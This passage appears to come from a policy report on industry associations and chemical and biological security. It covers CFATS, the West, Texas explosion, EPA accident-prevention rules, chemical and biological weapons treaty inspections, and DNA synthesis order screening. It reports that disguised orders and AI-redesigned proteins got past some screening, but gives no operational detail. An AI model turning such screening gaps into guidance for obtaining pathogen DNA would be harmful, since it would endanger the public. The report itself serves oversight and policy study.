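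Congress renewed CFATS four times. After the Senate voted for a three-year extension in 2020, the association publicly thanked the senators responsible (Security Magazine, *US Senate passes bill to extend CFATS*, 2020). In July 2023 the House passed a two-year extension by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer recess (Axios, 2023). The programme expired at the end of the month, and CISA cancelled its inspections. An association spokesman told Bloomberg Government that CFATS was "an anti-terrorism program" and not one "you want to see expire or go away" (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*).

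The association has since campaigned to bring CFATS back. It paid for articles such as the American Chemistry Council's *Congress must act on chemical security before terrorists do* (2023), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate to pass the House bill. Supporters in Congress also tried to restore the programme through amendments. Representative Andrew Garbarino drafted one to set aside $70 million for it, and Representative Laurel Lee proposed another to the annual defence bill. 3E, a chemical-compliance company, reported that Lee's amendment had wide support among industry groups.

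None of this had worked by September 2026, when GAO still described CFATS as discontinued. The government's remaining help for plants had also shrunk. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 a year later, and the agency cut most of the on-site assessments in ChemLock, its voluntary programme. Representatives of the American Chemistry Council, two other associations and six companies told GAO that the loss of watchlist vetting was the most serious problem. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to vet workers voluntarily, but the department refused in August 2026, citing legal, privacy and resource problems.

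It is hard to say how much security has suffered, because CISA has not assessed the effect of the lapse and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. The association's members still have their own code, while most other plants can now decide how much security they need.

The campaign counts in the association's favour, because the association has spent three years asking the government to inspect its members. The law it wants back also suits those members, since it binds their competitors and does not regulate process design, but their self-interest does not make the law a weaker safeguard. The two episodes suggest that an association finds it much easier to stop a bill than to pass one. In 2002 the industry's side only had to keep Corzine's bill from a vote, and in 2023 a single senator's objection held up a bill that industry and almost the entire House supported.

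### West, Texas, and the fertiliser associations

On 17 April 2013 a fire at a farm supplier in the town of West, Texas, detonated tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser also used to make bombs. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. In 2016 federal arson investigators concluded that someone had started the fire deliberately, a finding that others disputed.

The Fertilizer Institute represents manufacturers and distributors in this trade, and the Agricultural Retailers Association represents farm suppliers. The institute had supported a 2007 law to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate in order to keep it from bomb-makers, but the government never finished the regulations needed to apply the law. After the explosion, both associations opposed adding ammonium nitrate to the federal accident-prevention rule, arguing that it was safe to store if sites followed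 the existing workplace-safety standard.

That standard was weak. It required sprinklers only in buildings that held more than 2,500 tons, far more than the site in West had. The government also rarely checked whether sites followed it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace-safety regulator, had last inspected the West site in 1985.

In 2014 the two associations founded ResponsibleAg, a voluntary audit scheme. Every three years, a trained auditor checks each participating site against a long list of federal rules on the environment, workplace safety, transport and security. The site must correct any failings before it can be certified. More than 2,000 sites signed up within a few years, out of several thousand farm suppliers in the country.

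ResponsibleAg's audit every three years is a real improvement for a site that no government inspector has visited in decades, even though a code that only repeats the law normally adds little. The program therefore probably helped with enforcement among the suppliers that joined, though they may well have been the more careful ones. It did not fix the weak standard, because a site could pass the audit without sprinklers if the law did not require them.

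The associations also kept resisting stricter rules. In 2015 OSHA issued a memorandum that would have brought many farm suppliers' ammonia tanks under its process-safety standard. The associations sued, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck the memorandum down because OSHA had not first asked for public comment.

### The accident-prevention rule

The explosion in West also reopened a much larger dispute. In 1990, with Bhopal in mind, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to prevent accidental chemical releases "to the greatest extent practicable". The resulting Risk Management Program now covers about 11,500 facilities. Each must estimate the effects of its worst possible accident, run a prevention programme and file a plan with the agency.

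Four months after the explosion, President Obama ordered a review of these rules, citing it and other accidents, and EPA amended them in January 2017. The amendments required some plants to study safer technology, made outside audits mandatory after certain accidents, and gave the public more information. They did not add ammonium nitrate to the list of regulated chemicals, so the rule would still not have covered the explosion that prompted the review.

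An industry coalition that included the American Chemistry Council asked the new Trump administration to reconsider the amendments and suspend them in the meantime. It argued, among other things, that the arson finding undercut the reason for the rule and that disclosing more information could help terrorists. EPA postponed the amendments until February 2019. In August 2018 a federal appeals court struck down the delay because the Clean Air Act allows the agency to suspend a rule for only three months while reconsidering it. The ruling brought the amendments into effect, but EPA repealed the safer-technology and audit requirements in December 2019, before the 2021 date when plants would have had to meet them.

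The Biden administration restored and strengthened those requirements in March 2024. Industry groups challenged the new rule in court and asked EPA to reconsider it. The agency refused in December 2024, then announced in March 2025, under President Trump, that it would reconsider. It published its proposal in February 2026. The table compares the two versions, using EPA's *Fact Sheet* and figures from *Rulemaking Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), in which New York, California and other states oppose the change.

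| | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Study of safer technology | 1,489 refineries and chemical plants, including their existing processes | New processes only, in any industry |
| Duty to carry out at least one safer measure | 662 plants | None |
| Outside audits | After one accident | None, or after two accidents within five years |
| Hazard information | Plants give it to nearby residents on request | EPA publishes a limited amount online |
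| Workers' authority to stop a dangerous process | At the most hazardous processes | None |

Even the 2024 rule did not require any plant to adopt an inherently safer process. The 662 plants could instead choose a "passive" measure, such as a containment wall, or an alarm or procedure that gave similar protection.

The attorneys general calculate that the proposal would cut the number of processes under study by 92 per cent. This overstates the cut, because it compares a total of 4,429 processes with 350 a year. Over five years, the usual interval between hazard reviews, the proposal would cover about 1,750 processes. All of them would be new, however, and the states say that most of the danger comes from old equipment.

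Plants have until May 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 rule, so almost ten years after EPA first adopted a safer-technology requirement, no plant has had to meet it. The industry sought each delay and repeal. But each also followed a change of president, and nobody can tell how much the lobbying contributed.

### Cost, results and disclosure

The American Chemistry Council (ACC) welcomed the proposal on the day EPA announced it. *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal* (2026) praised a "data-driven, performance-focused approach" and said that decades of success had helped to reduce chemical incidents by 80 per cent, but gave no starting year for that figure. ACD, the chemical distributors' association, said the 2024 rule had made the programme costlier and harder to follow without effectively preventing incidents. EPA similarly argues that accidents have been declining and that it has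 no specific data showing the 2024 requirements would reduce them further.

The attorneys general reply that the law requires as much prevention as is practicable, not a downward trend in accidents. They add that plants report accidents late, so the latest years always look better than they were, and that a count of accidents is a poor measure of the risk of the rare catastrophes Congress had in mind. They also object to imposing requirements on a plant only after it has had accidents.

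EPA expects the proposal to save industry $235 million to $242 million a year, an average of about $20,000 per facility, although much of the saving would go to refineries and chemical plants. Since 2004, facilities in the programme have reported more than 2,800 incidents, 113 deaths, about 20,000 people injured or seeking treatment and $6.74 billion in property damage, according to a tally in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* by the environmental law group Earthjustice.

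That is roughly $300 million of property damage a year, so the requirements would have to prevent about four-fifths of it to cover their cost through reduced property damage alone, which no safety rule is likely to do. Counting deaths, injuries and evacuations brings the benefits closer to the costs, but the case for the rule depends largely on the chance of an accident far worse than any in these figures. EPA relied partly on such unquantified benefits when it judged the costs reasonable in 2024. The association's argument about cost is so far stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge, though it would be more persuasive if it included an estimate of what a catastrophe would cost.

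The association also points to Responsible Care, but the code can't replace the rule for most plants. Nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo Responsible Care audits, and even if the federal programme covered all of them, they would be only about a tenth of the facilities in that programme.

The industry worries that a public list of dangerous chemicals and their locations would also help attackers. ACD supports most of the 2026 proposal but objects to EPA's plan to put information online, where anyone could read it. In a later statement, ACD asked the agency to keep sensitive details in government reading rooms and with local emergency planning committees.

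The states answer that residents cannot prepare for an accident if they do not know what hazards are nearby, and that some residents need the information in a language other than English. They want EPA to restore its online database, with maps.

Both sides have a point, and what should be public probably depends on the type of information. Neighbours need to know which chemical could reach them and what to do if it does. They have much less use for details of where a tank is most vulnerable. Reading rooms protect such details, but few people will visit one before an emergency. If terrorists are likely to use public data to choose a target, that is also a reason to keep less of the chemical on site, which the safer-technology requirement was meant to encourage.

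In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) said a final rule was expected later in the year, and in late September Earthjustice still described the change as a proposal. Another court case is likely to follow. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) notes that industry, states or environmental groups have challenged every version of the rule since 2017, and that most of those cases are still pending.

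## Why chemical makers backed a weapons treaty and drug makers resisted one

In the 1990s, two American industries faced possible international inspections of their plants. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private factories as well as military sites. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) helped write the inspection rules and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. Meanwhile, diplomats were negotiating inspections for the older Biological Weapons Convention, which had none. The drug and biotechnology associations opposed a central part of that plan, and the US government rejected the whole plan in 2001.

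### What the chemical treaty requires of private plants

The treaty covers civilian plants because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Its three lists, called schedules, rank chemicals by how directly they lead to a weapon and how widely industry uses them. A much larger class, discrete organic chemicals, includes most other carbon compounds. The table uses Senator Joseph Biden's estimates from an April 1997 hearing, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

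| Class | Contents | Who must report | Expected in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2 | Direct precursors with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3 | Indirect precursors with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
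| Discrete organic chemicals | Most other carbon compounds | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some | Up to 1,800 companies |

Firms reported through annual declarations, which for most were three-page forms giving the plant's location and general level of production. Refineries, plastics makers and breweries had no duties.

Routine inspections check that a plant's declaration is accurate and that the plant isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals. The Commerce Department expected about 40 inspections a year at American commercial sites. Before each one, the plant could help negotiate a "facility agreement" setting out what inspectors would see.

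A challenge inspection follows an accusation by another member country and can take place at any site, declared or not. The accuser does not have to name the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country. The host government then negotiates which rooms and records the inspectors may examine, under a procedure called managed access. If an American firm refuses entry, the U.S. government has to get a warrant.

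### How the chemical association helped the treaty through

Frederick Webber, the association's president, told the senators that it had worked on the treaty for nearly 20 years and had at first shared many of the critics' concerns, above all about trade secrets. Its representatives joined drafting sessions, helped develop the inspection rules and put them through "live-fire tests over and over again". A White House fact sheet archived by the Federation of American Scientists, *Industry, business support CWC*, reported seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. Companies also tested the government's draft forms.

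Through this work, the industry won facility agreements, personal liability for inspectors who leak secrets and, according to Biden, many of the thresholds and exemptions. Under the thresholds, a plant making 29 tons of phosgene, an old war gas on Schedule 3, would have nothing to declare, so inspectors could reach it only through a challenge inspection. But without thresholds, inspectors would have had to divide their time among thousands of plants that posed little risk.

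Webber said the association felt a duty to stop others from turning its members' products into weapons, and wanted to hold other countries to rules that the United States already followed. American firms faced strict export controls, and the treaty would restrict their foreign competitors too.

Chemical makers also had a large commercial motive. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it, a penalty the United States had insisted on. The association estimated that $500 million to $600 million a year of American firms' two-way trade would be at risk if the Senate refused to ratify. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, likewise warned of hundreds of millions of dollars in lost sales.

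Inspections were cheap by comparison. The Commerce Department later put the typical cost to a company at $54,000 per inspection, so 40 inspections a year would cost the industry about $2.2 million. This comparison uses lost trade rather than lost profit, and the inspection figure leaves out paperwork and the possible theft of secrets. But the gap is so wide that the association's support made commercial sense even if its members cared nothing about chemical weapons.

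The threat to existing trade with friendly countries explains the association's support for the treaty better than the motive that the treaty's opponents suspected. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the association might want to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. Webber called such charges "shameful", and the Commerce Department's witness testified that the treaty would not oblige the United States to relax its export controls on Iran or Libya.

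Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, objected that the association spoke for only 191 companies while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He also quoted the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who thought that large firms could cope with the rules far better than small ones and would benefit from the barrier to competition. Rumsfeld may have been right about the paperwork, but by Webber's count only about 200 facilities faced both reporting and inspection, and most of them belonged to the association's members. The association is therefore unlikely to have backed the treaty to burden smaller rivals.

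Members did not entirely agree. Kathleen Bailey, a researcher at a national weapons laboratory, read out a letter in which the president of Sterling Chemicals expressed "serious misgivings". Webber answered with a letter of support that about 40 executives, including another from Sterling, had signed the day before.

Bailey worried about espionage. In government trials at two industrial chemical plants, researchers analysed soil and water from outside the buildings. At one plant they could still detect a chemical at least three weeks after production of the batch ended, and at the other they identified the product and some details of the process. Managed access would not prevent this, since a dishonest inspector could secretly take a sample without entering the building.

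Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) records that the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997. Approval required 67 votes, so the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it. Nobody can tell whether the association changed that many votes, but its support made it much harder to argue that the treaty would ruin the chemical industry.

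Early experience with inspections was reassuring. The House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001), the record of a hearing in September 2000, includes findings by Congress's audit office on seven chemical companies that had been inspected. All seven were satisfied that they had protected their secrets, and none reported bad publicity. Their reported costs ranged from about $6,000 to $107,000. Seven is a small sample, though, and a company might not know that an inspector had stolen a secret.

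### What the drug and biotechnology associations wanted

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no means of checking that countries comply. The Soviet Union had joined it and still built an enormous secret weapons programme. In 1995 member countries began to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement, to make cheating harder. By 2001 the draft had three main parts:

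- annual declarations of the sites most useful to a weapons programme
- visits that required no accusation, either to declared sites chosen at random or to clear up questions about a declaration
- investigations of a suspected violation, similar to the chemical treaty's challenge inspections

Two associations spoke for most of the American companies concerned. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) represented the large drug makers, and the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) had more than 650 members. PhRMA did not oppose the protocol outright. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), a joint article by PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, reports that both groups backed annual declarations and challenge investigations. The federation, which supported the protocol, also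 considered visits without an accusation essential, while PhRMA thought them not worth the risk to companies' secrets and reputations. Both groups wanted American law to let a plant's own managers, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see.

The associations had already fought over visits in 1998. That July the presidents of PhRMA, BIO and the Animal Health Institute, which represents makers of animal medicines, wrote to the national security adviser and two other senior officials. They asked the government to withdraw a paper proposing "clarification visits" to settle questions about declarations. According to Seachrist, who covered the dispute for the trade publication BioWorld Today, they called such a visit a "low-hurdle challenge inspection", because a company would get the bad press of an accusation without anyone having produced evidence against it. They preferred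 a system in which the accusing country first put its case to a tribunal in secret. If the tribunal agreed, inspectors would arrive within hours.

The associations worried most about trade secrets. At the 2000 hearing Roger Majak, a Commerce Department official, explained why these are harder to protect in biology. A chemical plant's secret often lies in one catalyst or technique, which the firm can keep from inspectors fairly easily. A biotechnology firm's secret may be the genetic material of a living organism, and anyone who leaves with a sample could grow more. Majak concluded that sampling was "out of the question".

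Machinery that can grow dangerous microbes is also common in breweries, bakeries and waste plants, so finding it proves very little. Majak thought this made false accusations more likely than in the chemical industry. Woollett (1998), in *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, set out PhRMA's demand that any monitoring be based on due process and the presumption of innocence, and also listed expensive new regulations as a concern.

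The associations also doubted that routine visits would catch anyone. A weapons maker who knew inspectors were coming could flush the pipes with bleach, and a modern plant can sterilise itself in hours.

It is consistent to argue that inspectors would learn a company's secrets but miss a weapons programme, because a cheat can remove a batch of anthrax for the day of a visit, while a firm cannot remove its whole production process. But the visits were meant mainly to deter countries from using commercial plants for weapons work, rather than to catch them in the act. *Allergic Reaction* (Rosenberg, 2001) cites Douglas MacEachin, a former senior CIA official, who reasoned that a country would ideally hide its weapons work in a commercial plant. If inspectors might visit that plant and notice that its equipment didn't fit its stated purpose, the country would have to build a secret site instead,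 which would be more expensive and riskier to conceal.

The associations' alternative would probably have been weaker than random visits. An investigation based on evidence is more likely to find something, but it requires a government that already has the evidence and is willing to make the accusation. Random visits would have happened without one. By September 2000, more than three years after the chemical treaty took effect, no country had asked for a challenge inspection under it.

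### Whether the lobbying killed the protocol

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other countries that the United States could not support the draft protocol "even with changes". Protecting business secrets was one reason, and *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives several others. The United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites, so any list of declared sites would be nearly arbitrary. Declarations and visits could expose weaknesses in American defences against germ weapons. Some countries also wanted to use the protocol to dismantle controls on exports of sensitive technology.

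Several of these objections went further than the industry's. PhRMA had accepted annual declarations, but Mahley argued that no such declarations could be accurate or complete. Dropping every visit that PhRMA disliked would not have answered his main criticism.

The government had also overruled the associations before. American negotiators put forward the clarification visits six weeks after receiving the 1998 letter, and the final draft included both kinds of visit the industry had fought. In September 2000 Mahley testified that the United States was confident it could protect confidential information by the time a protocol took effect. Ten months later, after a new president had taken office, he called the safeguards insufficient, though the industry's main worries had not changed.

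The industry had more influence over the draft's contents. Rosenberg, who led the scientists' working group on the protocol, blamed the United States for several of the draft's weaknesses. American negotiators had ruled out sampling during visits, given the host country control over access and opposed declarations by any production plants except those making vaccines. Rosenberg noted that the biotechnology industry also wanted the limits on sampling and access. The US government then rejected the draft, partly because it was too weak to catch cheats. Lobbying may therefore have helped to defeat the protocol indirectly, by weakening it.

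It is unclear how much of the weakening came from industry, because the Defense Department and the CIA also had secrets to protect. Rosenberg believed that officials had encouraged companies to complain and then used the complaints "as a shield" for government concerns that they preferred not to state. Rosenberg campaigned for the protocol and so had reason to blame officials who opposed it, but the Defense Department's testimony in 2000 shows that it wanted strict limits on declarations and visits for its own reasons.

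Later events also suggest that the U.S. government would have rejected the protocol even without lobbying. Tucker's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* reports that the Obama administration reviewed the question in 2009 and likewise concluded that a binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification". Agreement would have been uncertain even with American support, because China, Iran, Pakistan and others had serious objections to the 2001 draft.

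Member countries are still trying to strengthen the treaty. At a working group meeting held for this in Geneva in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Biotechnology firms have meanwhile taken positions on a narrower safeguard, laws that would make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

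### Why the two industries differed

PhRMA and BIO also supported the chemical treaty, according to the White House fact sheet, so the difference between the industries was not simply that chemical makers were more public-spirited. A challenge inspection could take place at a drug company's laboratory as easily as at a chemical plant. The treaty placed a fairly small burden on most drug makers, which would only have to fill in the short form, if that. Still, their support shows that they objected to particular kinds of inspection in biological plants rather than to foreign inspectors in general.

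The two industries probably responded differently in large part because compliance is easier to verify for chemical weapons than for biological ones. An inspector can compare what enters a chemical plant with what leaves it and look for a missing quantity. That comparison fails in biology because microbes multiply. Precursors for chemical weapons also come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. The chemical industry could therefore accept a narrow set of inspections that had a reasonable chance of working, while drug makers faced similar risks for a less certain benefit.

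European drug and biotechnology companies worked with the same biology, yet Rosenberg reports that they cooperated with governments that supported the protocol. Some belonged to the same multinational groups as the American firms. Other countries, mostly American allies, reported 12 trial visits and concluded from all of them that visits without an accusation would be useful and could be run without exposing confidential information. This evidence weakens the technical argument, though governments that favoured the protocol ran most of the trials. It also suggests that companies take a position partly in response to what their own government wants.

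The trade penalty best explains why the chemical association lobbied so hard in 1997. The biological draft's export provisions were only guidelines, so an American drug company had little to lose if its government stayed out. But the penalty can't explain why the chemical industry began cooperating, since the association had been working on the treaty since the late 1970s, long before the Senate's vote put any trade at risk.

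Reputation may have mattered more at that stage. Chemical makers already had a bad name. The Bhopal disaster made it worse, and they later tried to repair it with Responsible Care. Supporting a ban on poison gas was a good way to show that they had nothing to do with it. Drug makers were known for curing people, and a visit from weapons inspectors could only raise doubts. Majak thought inspections might help them too, because a company that had been cleared would be glad of it if a suspicious disease broke out nearby, but the associations were evidently not persuaded.

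Early involvement in the design probably helped the chemical association become comfortable with inspections, but the association got involved partly because it had an interest in having a treaty. PhRMA offered technical advice while describing itself as "not a principal force" behind the protocol. Its members had less experience with inspections, and some of it was bad. In 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana under a separate agreement, and the State Department's poor handling of the visit left the industry warier.

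The US government could have built confidence by running trial inspections with drug companies, as the chemical association had done in its own plants. The Defense Department made a trial visit to one vaccine plant in 1995, but the United States never gave the negotiators an official report on any trial. In 2004, three years after the government rejected the protocol, a group of senior American industry scientists and managers worked with CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, to draw up detailed plans for trial inspections. The group was testing whether inspectors could monitor the biological treaty without exposing trade secrets.

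## DNA synthesis companies and the screening of orders

Negotiators designed the failed biological weapons protocol to stop governments from misusing places such as drug plants. Companies that make DNA to order, however, have to worry about individual customers, who might be able to build a dangerous virus if they buy the right DNA. Some of these companies began screening orders years before the US government issued any guidance, and several now want Congress to require every supplier to screen them.

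### Making DNA to order

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order, usually for drug companies, universities and contract research firms. The customer sends a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four chemical units of DNA. The company builds the molecule and ships it, either as a gene hundreds or thousands of letters long or as shorter pieces called oligonucleotides. Biologists use this DNA to develop vaccines and drugs, among other things. Some laboratories now make their own DNA with machines called benchtop synthesisers.

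*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists in New York State made a working poliovirus using only its published sequence and DNA that anyone could buy. In 2006, a reporter for *The Guardian* invented a company and had a piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The piece contained 78 of the virus's 185,000 letters and posed almost no danger, but the story showed that many suppliers did not always check what they were selling.

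Experts disagree about how much screening matters. Some consider it largely for show, because turning DNA into a working virus takes laboratory skills that are hard to learn from written instructions, and because people can get pathogens in other ways. Others think that better techniques and advice from AI are putting the necessary skills within reach of more people. In 2018 a Canadian team published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which experts had considered infeasible.

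DNA suppliers share a reputation, so they have a reason to screen even if the risk is small.

### Two codes in one month

In the summer of 2006, seven firms formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis to prevent misuse and to lobby for clear rules before anything went wrong. They had seen the risk of unclear rules in a 2004 law, which made the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years but defined the virus so broadly that a company might have broken the law by making DNA from the smallpox vaccine. The group worked with the FBI on a way for companies to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

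Five German companies founded a separate group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in 2007. Under its draft code, a computer compared each order with GenBank, the US government's public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert identified the closest match. If that match was worrying, the company investigated the customer before making the DNA. Many suppliers already worked roughly this way, but the experts' time was expensive and the price of DNA was falling.

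In July 2009 two of the largest DNA synthesis companies, GeneArt in Germany and DNA2.0 in the United States, proposed a cheaper screening method in which a computer would check orders against a preselected list of dangerous sequences and no human would analyse the results. Critics said this was less effective than what many firms were already doing, and the two companies had withdrawn the plan by September.

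The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009. On 19 November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). The five founders produced 80 per cent of all synthetic genes, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine. The consortium's protocol was very similar to the IASB's code. Software flagged suspicious orders, and a human expert had to review each one. GeneArt and DNA2.0, which had tried to do without human review in July, therefore committed themselves to it.

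Competition between industry groups seems to have favoured the stricter code, though it could easily have favoured the cheapest. This may be because the stricter code was already in circulation and outsiders could compare the two. The government was also about to publish draft guidance, which gave the firms another reason not to look careless.

That draft came out on 27 November. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the final version in October 2010, and it was voluntary, like both codes.

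| | Withdrawn proposal, July 2009 | IASB code | IGSC protocol | US guidance, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the order is compared with | A preselected list of dangerous sequences | GenBank | A database of regulated pathogens, plus GenBank or a similar databank | GenBank |
| Human role | None | An expert determines the closest match | An expert reviews every order the computer flags | Staff follow up with the customer if the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin |

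The guidance gave companies more information about which customers should raise concern and left them free to screen for dangerous sequences that no law regulated. But it recommended a "best match" test, which flags an order only if the known sequence most similar to it belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin. The government declined to recommend flagging every close resemblance because experts would have had to examine far more orders. Some in the industry complained that the guidance set a lower standard than the one they already followed.

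### What members of the consortium have to do

The IGSC's protocol has five parts:

1. The company screens the sequence. It compares the whole order with the consortium's database and at least one public databank. Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* notes that it also checks the proteins the DNA could encode. When the computer finds a possible pathogen or toxin, an expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to more checks on the customer, or rejects it.
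2. The company screens the customer. It collects contact details and an institution's name, and looks for the customer on national lists. Anyone who wants DNA from a regulated pathogen must also explain the intended use, and the company verifies that customer independently.
3. The company keeps records of both checks for eight years.
4. The company refuses orders that it cannot justify and reports suspicious ones.
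5. The company follows the laws on dangerous pathogens and on exports.

Only the fifth part of the code repeats the law, so the code asked companies to do much more than the law required. The fourth part is probably the hardest to carry out, because a supplier that reports customers to the police too readily may lose the trust of scientists whose trade secrets it handles. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* (Diggans and Leproust, 2019) explains that members also alert the rest of the consortium to any order that causes significant concern, so that the customer cannot simply try the next company.

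The consortium has revised the protocol several times. The 2017 version required annual updates to the pathogen database and limited sales of DNA from regulated pathogens to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research. Members also agreed not to make any sequence whose best match was smallpox. A 2020 revision recommended screening large mixtures of oligonucleotides. The third version, in September 2024, barred members from selling regulated pathogen DNA to resellers unless the resellers identified the final users.

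Checks on members are much weaker. A company has to show that it can screen orders before it joins, but the consortium doesn't test it again afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the American engineering biology group EBRC. The entrance test uses two sets of sequences, one of which contains about 1,000 mostly harmless ones. *Testing Sequence Screening*, a workshop report, describes both sets as "significantly out of date" and says that neither aims to be comprehensive.

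Testing a company's screening only when it joins the association is not enough, because the software and databases used for screening change constantly. Diggans and Leproust, who both worked for the manufacturer Twist Bioscience, warn that an update can reopen a gap that a company had already closed. Twist hired outsiders to attack its own system and shared the results with other members. Diggans and Leproust recommend that all suppliers do the same regularly.

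Members of the consortium have tried to agree on better tests. A working group published a plan for new test sequences in 2024 and became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. Epstein and colleagues report that by June 2026 the new body had not issued any test sets or standards. The delay is partly the government's fault, because officials had never specified which sequences companies should flag.

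### Suppliers outside the consortium

The consortium has grown well beyond its five founders and now includes BGI and Tsingke, two large Chinese suppliers. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, consider their membership significant because China has no national screening policy. They also found that major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

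There are many smaller DNA synthesis companies. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite a map of more than 700 suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without advertising it, so the share that screens is probably higher.

The market share that made the consortium look dominant in 2009 is a poor guide to safety. If members make 80 per cent of the world's genes, they can protect most legitimate trade from accidental misuse, but an attacker can choose a supplier from the other 20 per cent. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that roughly 80 per cent of suppliers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. It argues that not all of them need to, because an attacker who cannot tell which suppliers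 screen may be afraid to try any.

### What outside tests found

A team led by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the best-known test of suppliers, with the FBI's approval. The team placed orders with 38 companies for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people. Esvelt (2024) told the Senate that 36 of them shipped it. The results describe screening in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center.

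The delivery address was an office without a laboratory, which should have made suppliers suspicious. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that only one company noticed a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. It also reports that 12 of the 13 consortium members shipped the order, which leaves 24 of 25 among the other suppliers, so members did not do noticeably better than non-members.

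The comparison is limited because Esvelt's team disguised the orders. Existing procedures should have caught a plain order for the virus. Members may well be better than other suppliers at catching careless or naive customers, but this test could not have shown that.

The consortium called the study misleading. It said that suppliers knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. Esvelt testified that the buyer used a pseudonym and had no ties to influenza research. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and if the consortium is right, the test is weaker evidence of how suppliers would treat a stranger. But if members followed the consortium's protocol correctly and still shipped the DNA, the protocol was too weak to stop an order of this kind.

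The consortium published its third protocol about four months after the results came out. The stated purpose was to match new federal policy, and it is unclear whether the test influenced the protocol.

A second study, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested screening software instead of companies. Researchers from Microsoft, the manufacturers Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, and several security and screening organisations used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and checked whether the software would recognise the DNA encoding them. Some tools missed redesigned sequences. The team helped develop a fix, after which the software flagged 97 per cent of the dangerous orders.

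Horvitz (2026), Microsoft's chief scientific officer, later reported in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that two of four repaired tools could reliably detect stretches of redesigned DNA as short as 50 letters without further changes, which exceeded the standard in US policy. Upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still thinks the field urgently needs other approaches because AI design tools keep getting better.

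The *Science* study is a good example of how an industry can respond to a weakness, because the manufacturers helped to look for the problem and the fix came with the findings. In 2024, by contrast, outsiders found the problem and the consortium disputed it. The software repair has a narrower effect than one might infer from the 3 per cent figure, since it doesn't help at suppliers that don't screen, and no software can judge whether a customer is telling the truth.

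### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended common, mandatory screening standards. It also wanted federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need to set up a regulator. The industry's promises may have made that choice easier, but officials had been working on the guidance since 2007, before either code was finished.

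The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, reported in 2015 that compliance was widespread. It also noted that a funding condition would give companies a strong incentive to comply, because federally funded scientists bought so much of the DNA. California acted first, with a 2022 law that required its state university system to buy from suppliers with safeguards and to consider using the consortium's criteria.

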